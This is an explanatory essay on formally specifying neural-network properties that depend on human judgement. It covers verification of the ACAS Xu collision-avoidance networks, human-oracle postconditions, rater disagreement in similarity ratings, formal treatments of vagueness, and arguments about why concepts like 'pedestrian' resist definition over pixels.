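# Formal specification of human-judgement properties for machine learning systems

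## What does a formal specification say, and which properties resist one?

A formal specification is a precise statement of what a system must do that a program or a proof can check without relying on anyone's opinion. Checking programs against such statements goes back at least to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short routine for factorials always stops and returns the factorial of its input. He could prove this because mathematics already had a definition of the factorial. By contrast, Albarghouthi (2021) observes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can mathematically define tasks people now give to neural networks, such as recognising cats or translating English into Hindi.

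A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. Developers fit its internal constants to examples, mostly for tasks where they have no rules to write. For many such tasks, human judgement is the only standard of correctness. An image shows a pedestrian if people who look at it say it does, and two sentences mean the same thing if readers take them that way. Anyone who wants a guarantee about such a network has to find out how much of that judgement can be expressed as a checkable statement.

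### Preconditions and postconditions

The precondition is the part of a specification that fixes which inputs it covers. The postcondition fixes what must be true of the output for every covered input. Albarghouthi writes the two on either side of a call to the network f, in a notation borrowed from Hoare's 1969 logic for ordinary programs:

```
{ precondition }  r ← f(x)  { postcondition }
```

This triple means that for any x that makes the precondition true, running the network on x and storing the result in r must make the postcondition true. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the same condition as a formula: for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)). The condition does not depend on how the network computes its output.

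Albarghouthi's first worked example is about brightness. Let c be a particular image of a handwritten digit, made of 784 grey pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1.

```
{ |x − c| ≤ 0.1 }
r1 ← f(x)
r2 ← f(c)
{ class(r1) = class(r2) }
```

Here "class" picks out the label with the highest score. The precondition covers every image x in which no pixel differs from its counterpart in c by more than 0.1, and the postcondition requires the same label for x as for c. Albarghouthi glosses this as "changing the brightness should not change the classification". The formula in fact covers more than the gloss, because each pixel may move on its own: a faint speckle over the digit counts just as much as an even lightening. (The general name for this kind of property, an output that stays the same within a set distance of one given input, is local robustness.)

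The other example comes from aviation. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its rules in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, then built a prototype that replaced the table with 45 small neural networks taking up less than three megabytes. Each network receives five measurements: the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It returns a score for each of five advisories, namely "clear of conflict", which means carry on, and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The lowest score marks the best action. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks, of which this is the first:

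```
{ distance ≥ 55,947.691 ft, own speed ≥ 1,145 ft/s, intruder speed ≤ 60 ft/s }
r ← f(distance, angles, speeds)
{ score of "clear of conflict" in r ≤ 1,500 }
```

If the intruder is at least 17 kilometres away and far slower, the network must not give "carry on" a bad score. The precondition does not restrict the angles, so the property covers all of them.

According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software formulated the properties, which included deciding what "far away" means. They made that human judgement once, in advance, and expressed it as a number. A program can then check whether the property covers a given input and whether a given output passes. Albarghouthi thinks formulating the properties is the hard step. It takes a domain expert, and even the expert may miss cases.

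### What a verifier proves

Verification means proving that a system meets its specification on every covered input. Testing means trying some of them. A verifier searches for a counterexample, that is, a covered input on which the postcondition fails, and it either produces one, establishes that none exists, or runs out of time. Albarghouthi's smallest illustration needs no network at all, only a function that adds 1:

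```
{ x ≤ 0.1 }  r ← x + 1  { r ≤ 1 }
```

Setting x to 0.1 gives 1.1, so the property fails. But a tester who tried a million negative values of x would see it pass every time.

The same worry applies to the full-scale aircraft networks. Earlier certification work on the system had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues consider insufficient for networks because the inputs vary continuously and a faulty one can lie between any two that were tested. Their method, Reluplex, treats the network as a set of equations. Each of the network's 300 internal units passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Once the verifier fixes which of the two every unit does, only linear arithmetic remains, which is easy to solve, but in the worst case there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations to check. Reluplex delays these choices as long as it can, and often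 had to try both cases for only about a tenth of the units.

With this method they proved the first property on 41 of the 45 networks, in about 110 hours of computing, and the runs on the other four timed out. Tools have improved much since then. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three verifiers settled all 186 combinations of property and network in the aircraft benchmark, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, under a limit of 116 seconds for each combination.

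For now, a counterexample deserves more trust than a proof, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. A claimed proof is only as reliable as the verifier that produced it, and eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition returned at least one result that was wrong or lacked its counterexample. Ladner and colleagues name a longer-term goal of producing proofs that a second program can check.

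Rounding makes even counterexamples harder to check. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that fell outside the stated bounds by no more than a small tolerance. Loosening a bound changes the specification, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly refuted the loosened one. In 2026 the organisers therefore required inputs to satisfy the exact bounds.

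A proof also shows only that the specified property holds. None of the ten aircraft properties amounts to "the aircraft will not collide". Katz and colleagues leave it to later work to show that following the networks' advice avoids collisions.

### Too weak and too strong

When a property fails, an engineer can retrain the network or weaken the specification. One way to weaken it is to cover fewer inputs:

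```
{ x ≤ 0.1 }  r ← x + 1  { r ≤ 1 }      fails
{ x ≤ 0 }    r ← x + 1  { r ≤ 1 }      holds
```

The other is to accept more outputs:

```
{ x ≤ 0.1 }  r ← x + 1  { r ≤ 1 }      fails
{ x ≤ 0.1 }  r ← x + 1  { r ≤ 1.1 }    holds
```

Strengthening a precondition weakens the specification, because it then constrains the network's behaviour on fewer inputs.

Albarghouthi gives a more realistic example, in which someone wants to replace an image classifier f with a smaller and faster one, g. His specification requires the two to agree only on images close to some member of a chosen finite set. They would almost certainly not agree on every possible input, and requiring this would be pointless because most combinations of pixels are noise whose labels don't matter.

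A specification is too weak if it accepts behaviour that people would reject, and too strong if it rejects behaviour that people would accept. These terms compare a specification with human judgement, whereas "weaker" and "stronger", as used so far, compare one specification with another.

The brightness triple is too weak on its own, because a network that answers "7" to every image satisfies it for every choice of c. Widening the allowance from 0.1 to 0.5 doesn't rule out this network, and it also makes the triple too strong, because the precondition then covers a uniformly grey image, which the network must still classify as the original digit.

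One specification in the aircraft work was too strong. The second property has the same precondition as the first, and requires that "clear of conflict" never receive the worst of the five scores. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks it covered. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may keep turning for a while even though the intruder is far away. The verifier was correct, but the formula did not match what the people responsible for the system would accept. Further verification could not have revealed the mismatch, because their opinion is not part of the formula.

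### Properties with no formula

Compare the aircraft property with "there is a pedestrian in this image". The triple is easy enough to write in English:

```
{ x is a camera image of a street }
r ← f(x)
{ r = "yes" exactly when x shows a pedestrian }
```

Neither condition can be checked as written. The aircraft network receives a distance in feet, so "far away" needs only a threshold on that number. An image network receives pixel values, and no threshold on any of them defines a pedestrian. *RBT4DNN* (2025), a paper on testing networks against written requirements, gives the example of "in the same lane". Defining that phrase over pixels would mean encoding variations such as solid, dashed and double lines, worn paint, bends in the road and changes in the light. The phrase is also a natural precondition ("if the car ahead is in the same lane, then..."), so the difficulty affects inputs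 as well as outputs. Cordeiro and colleagues find it in the most basic precondition, "x is an input the network will really meet", which in most cases has no precise definition.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, asked what the specification could be for the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects. Bollig (2026) raises the same problem at the start of the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, remarking that if we could write down when a picture shows a dog, we would probably not need the network.

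One response is to specify the whole system instead of its perception component. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, call it "very hard, if not impossible" to specify a task that mimics human perception, but they readily specify an emergency braking system by requiring that whenever the vehicle is moving, its distance to every object exceeds a fixed minimum. This is a formal property, and arguably the one that matters to the vehicle's passengers. But it constrains the whole vehicle and leaves the pedestrian detector without a specification of its own. The paper describes the constraints one can derive for the detector as guidance on where to look for counterexamples.

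The missing part is the human oracle, O(x), an imagined function that returns the judgement people would give on any input x. It has no known formula and is assumed for the sake of argument. The pedestrian postcondition then simplifies to r = O(x). Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a classifier goes wrong, uses a similar device. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) defines one type of classifier failure by comparing the classifier's label with an oracle's label. Cordeiro and colleagues also posit an unknown function that the network approximates, but theirs gives the right answer to the problem, which can differ from what people would say. If a pedestrian is hidden behind a van, for example, the right answer for a braking system may well be "yes", while everybody who looks at the image says "no".

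The oracle O makes the requirement easy to write but no easier to verify. Each image that people label reveals O at only one input, so collecting labels is a form of testing. A proof needs the value of O, or at least a bound on it, across all the covered inputs, which labels never provide. The notation also hides the large assumption that people would all give the same judgement, when they often disagree.

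A constructed example shows the difficulty in numbers. Suppose that a model f reads two sentences, s and t, and returns a score for how similar they are, from 0 for unrelated to 5 for the same meaning. Its buyers ask for scores that are "close to human ratings". With O(s, t) for the rating that people would give the pair, the request becomes:

```
{ s and t are English sentences }
r ← f(s, t)
{ 0 ≤ r ≤ 5  and  r is close to O(s, t) }
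```

A program can check the first half of the postcondition, but that half alone is far too weak, since a model that returns 2.5 for every pair passes. Requiring r = O(s, t) would be too strong, because a model that returns 4.1 where people give 4.2 would fail, though hardly anyone would complain. The buyers want something in between, which depends on what "close" means, for instance whether the score must be close for every pair or only on average.

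Verifiers already handle sentences using a proxy specification, a checkable condition that replaces a human judgement. One benchmark in the 2026 competition takes a sentence, generates rewordings meant to preserve its meaning, and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers (30 here) that a model uses to represent a sentence. The precondition is the smallest box that contains all of these lists, and the postcondition requires the same class for every point in the box. Two tools settled all 1,080 such specifications, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. These results are exact for the box, but a counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence, and a proof's relevance to the original sentence depends on the rewordings having kept their meaning, which is for O to judge.

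## What could "close to human judgement" mean as a postcondition?

The buyers of the similarity model asked for scores close to human ratings. If "close" means within half a point, their request becomes:

```
{ true }  r ← f(x)  { |r − h(x)| ≤ 0.5 }
```

Here x is a pair of sentences, and the precondition "true" holds for any input, so the triple applies to every pair. Albarghouthi uses the same precondition for a network that predicts how a pendulum will move, with the postcondition that the predicted state has no more energy than the current one. Physics provides the formula for energy, but nothing comparable provides h, the function that the specifier substitutes for the human oracle. There are at least four candidates for h, and a model can satisfy the triple under one and violate it under another.

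### Four readings of h

The simplest candidate is a table of recorded ratings, where h(x) is the number stored for x. A program can check the triple completely by running the model on each row. But h is undefined for any pair x outside the table, so the precondition must be narrowed from "true" to "x is in the table". A program that just looks up the stored answers then satisfies the triple.

A dataset's compilers also have to decide which number to store. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2023) report in *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity* that datasets of general text usually store the mean of five people's scores. Some compilers adjust the scores before averaging. For *SimLex-999* (2014), a collection of word pairs, about 50 people rated each pair from 0 to 6. Of the 500 raters, 32 had averages more than a point above or below the rest on a shared set of pairs, so the compilers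 moved those raters' scores by one point to compensate. With 50 raters per pair, this typically shifts a mean by 0.06 at most. With five raters, one such correction would shift it by 0.2, or 40% of the half-point allowance.

A second reading takes h(x) to be the average rating that a whole population would give. This average is defined for every pair, but it can only be estimated from a sample, and the sample size needed depends on the pair. Wang and colleagues had four trained raters score about 15,000 pairs of Chinese sentences, then had 15 more raters score 200 of those pairs. Where the first four had roughly agreed, the mean barely changed as more ratings were added. On contentious pairs, it fell and became stable only at around 15 raters. The first four also tended to give higher scores than the later 15, although all were native speakers rating the same sentences, so a specification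 of this kind has to name its population.

An average rating doesn't show how much the raters disagreed. Wang and colleagues give three sets of five ratings that all average 3.0: (3, 3, 3, 3, 3), (1, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5) and (2, 4, 2, 4, 3). They also had 15 people compare "Someone is grating a carrot" with "A woman is grating an orange food". The ratings ran from 0.5 to 4.5, with a mean of 2.4. A model that returned 2.4 would be within half a point of three of the 15 ratings.

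One can keep the spread by letting h(x) be the whole distribution of ratings. The triple must then change, because subtracting a distribution from a number does not give a distance. Either the model also returns a distribution, and the postcondition bounds how far apart the two distributions are, or the model still returns a number, and the postcondition sets the share of raters it must be close to, for instance "r is within 1 point of at least 60% of raters". Both versions can be tested on a sample, but they need many more ratings per pair. Models that learn from averages are poorly suited to the first version. Wang and colleagues compared the spread that two such models predicted with the spread among raters, and found correlations between −0.07 and 0.24. Large language models may do better. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites newer work in which their labels partly reproduce human patterns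 of disagreement. Using the whole distribution still gives careless ratings the same weight as considered ones.

That suggests the last reading, in which h(x) is the judgement people would reach on reflection, with their slips corrected. This may be what the buyers want, but it is the hardest to check, since no dataset contains it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) analyses data that come a little closer to it than most. Four annotators took 500 pairs of sentences, decided whether one followed from the other, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later they judged all the labels and reasons afresh, including their own, without knowing whose they were. The odds from the fitted models, converted to probabilities, imply that a typical annotator rejected their own earlier answer about 7% of the time (95% interval 2% to 21%) and departed from the consensus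 about 18% of the time. A good deal of the disagreement therefore seems to have remained after the second round, though there were only four annotators and rereading is a limited form of reflection.

Reflection may also fail to produce an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry describes "absolute" borderline cases, which no possible inquiry could settle. Its example is a man 1.8 metres tall. Neither measuring him again nor thinking harder about the word "tall" would settle whether he is tall. If some pairs of sentences are like this, h(x) has no value for them and the postcondition is neither true nor false.

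### One pair, five raters

Suppose that five people rate a pair 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and the model returns 3.8.

| Condition on r | Result for r = 3.8 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| within 0.5 of the mean (3.4) | distance 0.4 | passes |
| within 0.5 of the median (3) | distance 0.8 | fails |
| within 1 point of most raters | 3 of 5 | passes |
| within 1 point of at least four raters in five | 3 of 5 | fails |
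| within 1 point of every rater | 3 of 5 | fails, as any score would |

No output can satisfy the last row because no number is within one point of both 2 and 5. The first two rows are both reasonable ways to fill in a table, but they give different results for the same output.

The first row can also be read as an estimate of the population average. The five ratings have a standard deviation of 1.14, so their mean has a standard error of 1.14/√5, or about 0.51, which is as large as the allowance. The buyers can therefore infer very little about the population from the model's pass by a tenth of a point. Twenty raters with the same spread would halve the standard error. If the person who answered 5 had overlooked a "not" and would give 2 on rereading, the mean would fall to 2.8 and the model would be a full point away from it.

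Another difficulty is that the triple demands closeness on every pair. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) contrasts learned models with tax software, where a single wrong tax return is a bug. Users of a learned model expect some wrong answers and ask how often it is right, so the buyers might accept an average error below 0.5. That bound is a property of f together with a stated distribution of inputs, so it cannot be the postcondition of a single call, which constrains only one output. Establishing the bound from samples takes statistics as well as logic.

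### The right order with the wrong scores

Published evaluations of similarity models rarely use a bound like 0.5. According to Wang and colleagues, the standard measures are correlations between the model's scores and the mean ratings. One of them, rank correlation, depends only on how similarly the scores and ratings order the pairs.

A model that halves every human rating, so that f(x) = h(x)/2, orders all pairs exactly as people do, and its rank correlation with them is 1. But its error on a pair is |h(x)/2 − h(x)| = h(x)/2, so on a scale from 0 to 5 it breaks the 0.5 bound for every rating above 1. Two sentences that people consider identical, rated 5, get 2.5. Linear correlation doesn't reveal these errors either, because halving keeps the points on a straight line.

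A model's scores can also be close to the human ones while its ranking is wrong. If people rate three pairs 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4, and a model returns 3.4, 3.2 and 3.0, every score is within 0.4 of the human one, but the rank correlation is −1.

Some LLM judges (large language models that grade outputs in place of people) behave like a milder version of the halving model. *Judging the Judges* (2025) compared many sets of machine-made judgements about the relevance of search results. Most ranked the search systems much as human judgements did, with rank agreement generally above 0.85, but their average scores differed from the human average and from one another. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore uses correlation only as a first filter, then applies Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two raters give the same score beyond what chance would produce.

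Which kind of measure is correct depends on the application. A search engine that shows the ten most similar documents needs only the order. A plagiarism checker that flags everything above 4 needs the scores themselves, and would never flag anything if it used the halving model.

### Why the ratings differ

A spread of ratings can have several causes, and the remedy for one is often useless for another.

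A term is vague if it has borderline cases. The rating scale in the Chinese study gives 4 to sentences that differ in "unimportant details" and 3 to sentences that differ in "important information". Raters will disagree about whether it is important that the orange food is a carrot. Hiring more raters would give a better estimate of how they split, but it wouldn't settle the question, so whoever writes the specification has to decide how to treat borderline cases.

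An ambiguous sentence has several separate meanings, so people rating it may be answering different questions. Chew and colleagues mention the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk". Suppose that raters compare it with "A caged bird can talk". Those who think the bird can talk might give 5, and those who think the cage can talk might give 2. The mean of 3.5 is then wrong for both readings. We can repair this by fixing the meaning before anyone rates, either by rewording the sentence or by storing a rating for each sense. This doesn't work for vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a speaker can say which sense of "child" they intended (offspring, or young person) but cannot make the word literally mean "under eighteen" just by intending it.

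Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, distinguishes vagueness from ambiguity using an invented word for numbers, "nice". If "nice" is true of numbers above 15, false of numbers below 13, and undefined for 13, 14 and 15, it is vague because its meaning is incomplete. If it instead has two complete definitions, "above 15" and "above 14", it is ambiguous because it has two meanings.

People can disagree even when they understand the words in the same way. Averaging their labels removes slips, but it also hides any stable differences in their standards. Chew and colleagues propose a test that uses annotators' verdicts on one another's labels. If approval depends mainly on the item, so that some items confuse everyone, a single right answer is plausible and a consensus label makes sense. If approval depends mainly on who wrote the label and who is judging it, the annotators have different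 standards, and the specification should define whose judgement counts or constrain the whole distribution. They expect most tasks to be a mixture. In their data, how often labels departed from the consensus varied more across items than across annotators, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the scale of the fitted model.

The right answer can change with context even when no one is confused or mistaken. "Take 5 mg daily" and "Take 50 mg daily" are near-duplicates to someone sorting documents by topic but dangerously different to a pharmacist. The specification can account for this by making the context c an input and referring to h(x, c), or by restricting the precondition to a single use. Neither change removes vagueness, since "tall for an eighteenth-century Frenchman" is more definite than "tall" but still has borderline cases.

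These categories are less distinct than the examples suggest. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, counts vagueness in word meaning as a form of ambiguity between many precise, very similar senses, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm" for "tall". One formal treatment of vagueness builds on this idea.

### Three treatments of "close"

Even if the buyers agree that h(x) is the mean, 3.4, "close" is still vague. Let d be the distance between the model's score and 3.4, so d = 0.4 for the score of 3.8.

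"Close" could mean within a sharp cut-off, as in the original triple, where it means d ≤ 0.5. This is standard practice. *Taming Vagueness in Formal Applications*, teaching material from UT Austin, rejects "the line must shut down if the machine gets hot" and accepts a version in which the compressor's temperature exceeds 150°F. A verifier can use such a condition directly, but the choice of cut-off is arbitrary. A score of 3.90 passes and 3.91 fails, though no rater would care about the difference. The same material asks students which formula captures "only rich people may invest", and counts a net worth above $10 million, a net worth above $100 million and an income above $1 million as all possibly correct. Each formula is clear, but they admit different investors.

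**Degrees of truth.** Fuzzy logic replaces true and false with numbers from 0 to 1. For the example, let "close" have degree 1 up to d = 0.25 and degree 0 from d = 0.75, falling in a straight line between them:

```
degree(d) = (0.75 − d) / 0.5      for 0.25 ≤ d ≤ 0.75
```

The score of 3.8 is then "close" to degree 0.7, and moving it by 0.01 changes the degree by only 0.02. López and Montero (2009), in *Formal Specification under Fuzziness*, write whole preconditions and postconditions in this way. Their example is "most of these apples are sweet", for eleven apples with measured sweetness. A sharp version requires more than six apples to exceed 175 on the sweetness scale. Only two do, so the statement is false. In the fuzzy version, an apple at 174 is sweet to degree 0.63, and the whole statement has degree 0.50 if "most" means the average of the degrees, or 0.63 if it means their median.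 The sharp result does not reflect that four apples miss the threshold by a single point. But the fuzzy result depends on two curves that someone must choose, and choosing the median over the average alone raises it by 0.13.

The sharp cut-off also comes back, because López and Montero accept a program only if its degree reaches a threshold α. In the similarity example, a degree of at least α means d ≤ 0.75 − 0.5α. With α = 0.5, this is d ≤ 0.5, the same condition the degrees were supposed to improve on.

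Fine objects that degrees give wrong results for combined statements. Under the usual rules, "not" subtracts from 1 and "and" takes the smaller value, so "3.8 is close and 3.8 is not close" has degree 0.3, when it ought to be plainly false. His own example is a blob on the border between pink and red. "It is pink" and "it is red" are both indefinite, but "it is pink and red" is false, because any way of drawing the line puts the blob on only one side. No rule that uses only the degrees of the two parts can get this right, since "it is pink and small" can have parts with the same degrees without being false.

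**Truth on all acceptable cut-offs.** Fine's alternative, supervaluation, is to evaluate a statement on every acceptable way of making the word precise. The statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose any cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 is an acceptable meaning of "close". A score of 3.6 (d = 0.2) is close on all of them and 4.2 (d = 0.8) on none. The score of 3.8 is close only if the cut-off is 0.4 or more, so "3.8 is close" is neither true nor false. The contradiction is now false, as it should be. "If 3.9 is close, then 3.8 is close" is true, although both of its parts are indefinite. This is useful because a specification can then require that, whatever "close" means, an output nearer the mean must not fail where one farther away passes.

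One drawback is that a buyer who asks whether the model passed on this pair, which falls in the gap, gets no answer. If the specification requires the statement to be true on all cut-offs, the gap counts as failure and the test becomes d ≤ 0.3. If it requires only that the statement not be false, the test becomes d ≤ 0.7. For a simple condition like this one, supervaluation therefore replaces one sharp cut-off with two. The limits of 0.3 and 0.7 are no less arbitrary than 0.5 was, a problem philosophers call higher-order vagueness. Oddly, supervaluation also counts "There is an exact distance at which closeness ends" as true, because it is true on every cut-off, even though no single distance is the end point on all of them.

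Standpoint logic, a related approach, gives each point of view its own set of acceptable precise meanings. *Computational Complexity of Standpoint LTL* (2024) traces it to work on interpreting vague language. *Model Checking Linear Temporal Logic with Standpoint Modalities* (Aghamov, Baier and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for checking whether every run of a system satisfies a formula that may include "according to a, it is conceivable that" and "according to a, it is unequivocal that". In the simplest variants, this check is in the same complexity class as the check without standpoints. A specification could therefore require an output to be acceptable from every stakeholder's standpoint, or from at least one. However, someone must first write each standpoint as a finite model, which for sentence similarity means writing down h once for each standpoint.

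### Berry's account: measured mimicry, then a judgement

Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that tasks of this sort can be formally specified. Berry argues that a system has to mimic people to do something that requires human intelligence, and that since nobody has a complete specification of the task, what people do in practice counts as correct. A requirements specification then consists of measures of the mimicry, criteria for acceptable values of those measures, and enough information about the context to justify the criteria.

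The worked example is a program that finds stop signs. Given 1,000 images, 200 of which contain a stop sign, it returns 400, of which 190 contain one. Its recall (the share of stop-sign images that it finds) is 190/200, or 95%. Its precision (the share of returned images that are correct) is 190/400, or 47.5%. If the purpose is to collect training images, the low precision is tolerable, because people can go through 400 images and discard the mistakes faster than they could search 1,000. In a self-driving car, nobody has time to discard the mistakes, and a car that keeps braking for imaginary signs will cause rear-end collisions. The scores alone cannot be the specification, because whether they are acceptable depends on how the program is used.

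Berry suggests setting the thresholds by measuring human performance. Each expert who helps label the reference images also gets a recall and a precision score, and the program should reach the average of each. Berry guesses that both averages would be about 99% for stop signs, which would make the program's 95% recall too low even for collecting training images.

In Berry's view, the final decision still does not follow from the numbers. Berry asks, for example, what to do when a system just misses one threshold and beats all the others. This describes engineering practice fairly, but it is compatible with a good deal of formality. Once the reference images and thresholds are fixed, a program can check that "recall is at least 99% on these images" without asking anyone, as with the table of ratings. People still have to judge whether the images represent the roads the car will drive on,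 whether 99% is enough there, and whether to accept a system that reaches 98.9%.

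## Why not simply define the property?

If someone could formally define what a pedestrian or a stop sign looks like, nobody would need to measure how well a program imitates people. The definition would express the human oracle as a formula, which a verifier could use like any other condition. Several researchers have argued that writing such a definition is infeasible, but their arguments prove less than they first seem to.

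### If it could be written down, nobody would need learning

Seshia and colleagues (2017) thought specifications for learned components were hard to write and "perhaps even impossible if the task involves a version of the Turing test". Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, give a reason, using the example of a network that controls a car and must slow down as soon as a stop sign comes into view. A specification of this requirement in terms of pixels would have to cover every position, shape and angle in which a stop sign can appear. They argue that anyone who could write this specification could turn it into a program that detects stop signs, which would make machine learning unnecessary.

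The step from definition to program is sound for a yes-or-no question. If a program can check whether "yes" is the right answer for an image, it can also answer the question. The step is weaker when there are many possible outputs. For example, checking that a school timetable has no clashes is easy, but finding such a timetable can be much harder.

People also use learning for other reasons. The developers of the aircraft networks already had their rules in a complete table and wanted something smaller. Seshia and colleagues mention networks that learn to sort lists, a task with an ordinary specification: the output must be in order and contain the same items as the input. Engineers' use of learning therefore suggests that they have no convenient definition, but does not prove that none exists.

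*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) proposes a rule that developers of a car's safety functions must program a requirement conventionally whenever that is an acceptable option, as it is when they can specify the requirement completely. The rule would apply to "Detect obstacles within 10 meters", which radar or laser sensors and signal processing can do, but not to "Detect all pedestrians within 10 meters". The obstacle requirement is enough for a car that only has to avoid things, but a car that cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles must identify which of them is a person.

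A more serious objection is that a trained network is itself a finite formula. Here is a very small one, which takes the brightness of two pixels, a and b:

```
g(a, b) = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a)
```

The function g gives the absolute difference between the two pixels. If the network answers "yes" whenever g exceeds 0.5, it defines "these two pixels differ strongly". A stop-sign detector can be an expression of the same kind with millions of terms. Verifiers such as Reluplex already treat networks as expressions like these. According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), verification can be solved exactly when the network and both conditions are piecewise linear, or made of flat pieces joined together, as g is.

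A detector that agreed with people on every image would be a definition of "stop sign" over pixels. Such a definition must exist if people give one answer per image, because there are only finitely many digital images. There are 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, possible images with 784 pixels and 256 grey levels per pixel. A list of all the ones that people would call a 7 would define "7", but nobody could compile it.

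What we lack is an independent way to show that a proposed definition is right. Suppose that g is now a stop-sign detector, and someone offers it as its own specification:

```
{ true }  r ← g(x)  { r = g(x) }
```

Every network satisfies this triple, including one that never finds a stop sign. Using g as the standard for a different network f is more informative, but a proof then establishes only that f agrees with g. Whether g agrees with people is still a question about O. Nobody can read a few million network weights and see whether they capture the intended property, but the definition used for Turing's factorial routine, n! = 1 × 2 × … × n, is so short that readers can see it is what they mean before they check any program against it.

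Kästner and colleagues agree that people use learning "exactly because we do not have a specification", but they think ordinary software differs only in degree. Most software has only informal documentation that covers part of its behaviour, though its programmers could in principle write a specification if asked. That seems to me untrue of some software, but this ability to write a specification is what is missing for image captions, where even the people judging a caption may disagree.

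Bollig adds that many other desirable properties of networks can be formalised, so the argument applies at most to a complete definition of the right answer.

### The grounding problem

A natural way to define a pedestrian is by parts. Salay and Czarnecki write out such a condition in logic, which in simplified form is:

```
x shows an object, and there are l, l′, t, a, a′, h in x such that
    Leg(l), Leg(l′), Torso(t), Arm(a), Arm(a′), Head(h),
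    l ≠ l′,  a ≠ a′,  and the parts connect properly
```

The formula leaves out any pedestrian whose arm is missing or hidden. But Salay and Czarnecki's main objection is that a program cannot evaluate it, because it defines "pedestrian" using "leg", "torso", "arm" and "head", and nobody has a complete definition of those in terms of pixels either. They call this the grounding problem.

Dictionary definitions have the same problem. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, look up "pedestrian" and find "a person going on foot", which excludes people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" includes them, but the dictionary defines "person" using "human", and the search continues "without ever reaching a fixed point". They note that every non-mathematical definition has this weakness. The weakness matters most when the concept is far removed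 from the data, as "human" is from an array of pixels.

A chain of definitions is acceptable if it ends in something the program can measure, as "far away" did in the aircraft property. The chain for "pedestrian" would have to end in pixel values, and splitting the concept into parts may not bring it any closer to them. A trouser leg on its own can look like a post, and people may recognise it as a leg only because they see the body above it. In that case, the definition of "leg" depends on "pedestrian", the concept it was supposed to help define.

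Someone could instead train a detector for each part and use the detectors in the formula, but their errors would compound. If each of the six detectors finds its part 95% of the time, and their misses are independent, all six succeed on only about 74% (0.95⁶) of the images in which every part is visible.

Salay and Czarnecki think a different specification language could partly solve the problem. A wire-frame model of a body with movable parts captures the idea behind the formula, and a program can try to fit it to an image. Developers still train such models partly from examples, but Salay and Czarnecki accept them as specifications because people can interpret the representation. People can therefore inspect the definition's structure, though the examples still determine part of what counts as a match.

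Delseny and colleagues would fill the remaining gap with data. They regard the training set as part of the specification, and in some cases as the only way to specify what the system should do, so they want it to be as correct and complete as written requirements must be. Salay and Czarnecki object that a training set is not an adequate substitute for written requirements, because it is necessarily incomplete, may underrepresent rare but dangerous cases, and can become outdated as road conditions change. The two positions are partly compatible, because labelled images can show that a definition is wrong, though not that it is right.

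### A perfect distance would already solve the task

A specification could perhaps define similarity instead of "pedestrian" or "7", and require that images similar to a labelled example receive the same label. Lemma 4 of *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, concerns how difficult this would be.

Let dist(x, x′) be a function that assigns a number to any two inputs. It is aligned with the oracle if, for every input x, every x₁ with the same label as x, and every x₂ with a different label:

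```
dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)
```

This condition is demanding because every image of a 3 must be closer to every other 3, however differently written, than to any 5. Measuring distance by the number of changed pixels does not satisfy it, since the paper shows that changing only 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5.

Ordinary distance can fail even when the concept is trivial. Suppose the inputs are numbers from 0 to 10, and people call those below 5 "low" and the rest "high". The number 4 is low, but it is closer to 5, which is high, than to 0, which is low. An aligned distance exists, equal to 0 for two numbers on the same side of the boundary and 1 otherwise. But to write it down, one must already know that the boundary is at 5.

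More generally, Lemma 4 states that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with the oracle. The proof shows how to turn either one into the other.

Start with an aligned distance and one labelled example of each digit, a₀ to a₉. To classify a new image x, find the nearest example and return its label. This is a nearest-neighbour classifier, and it is always right:

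1. The image x has some true label y, which the classifier does not know.
2. The example a_y has the same label as x, and every other example has a different one.
3. By alignment, x is therefore closer to a_y than to any other example.
4. The nearest example is a_y, so the classifier returns y.

The published proof is longer and uses limits of sequences, but the definition of alignment is enough. These steps assume that x shows a digit, but the paper's oracle also has a "garbage" label for images that people would not call any digit. If alignment holds for that label too, adding one garbage example covers those images.

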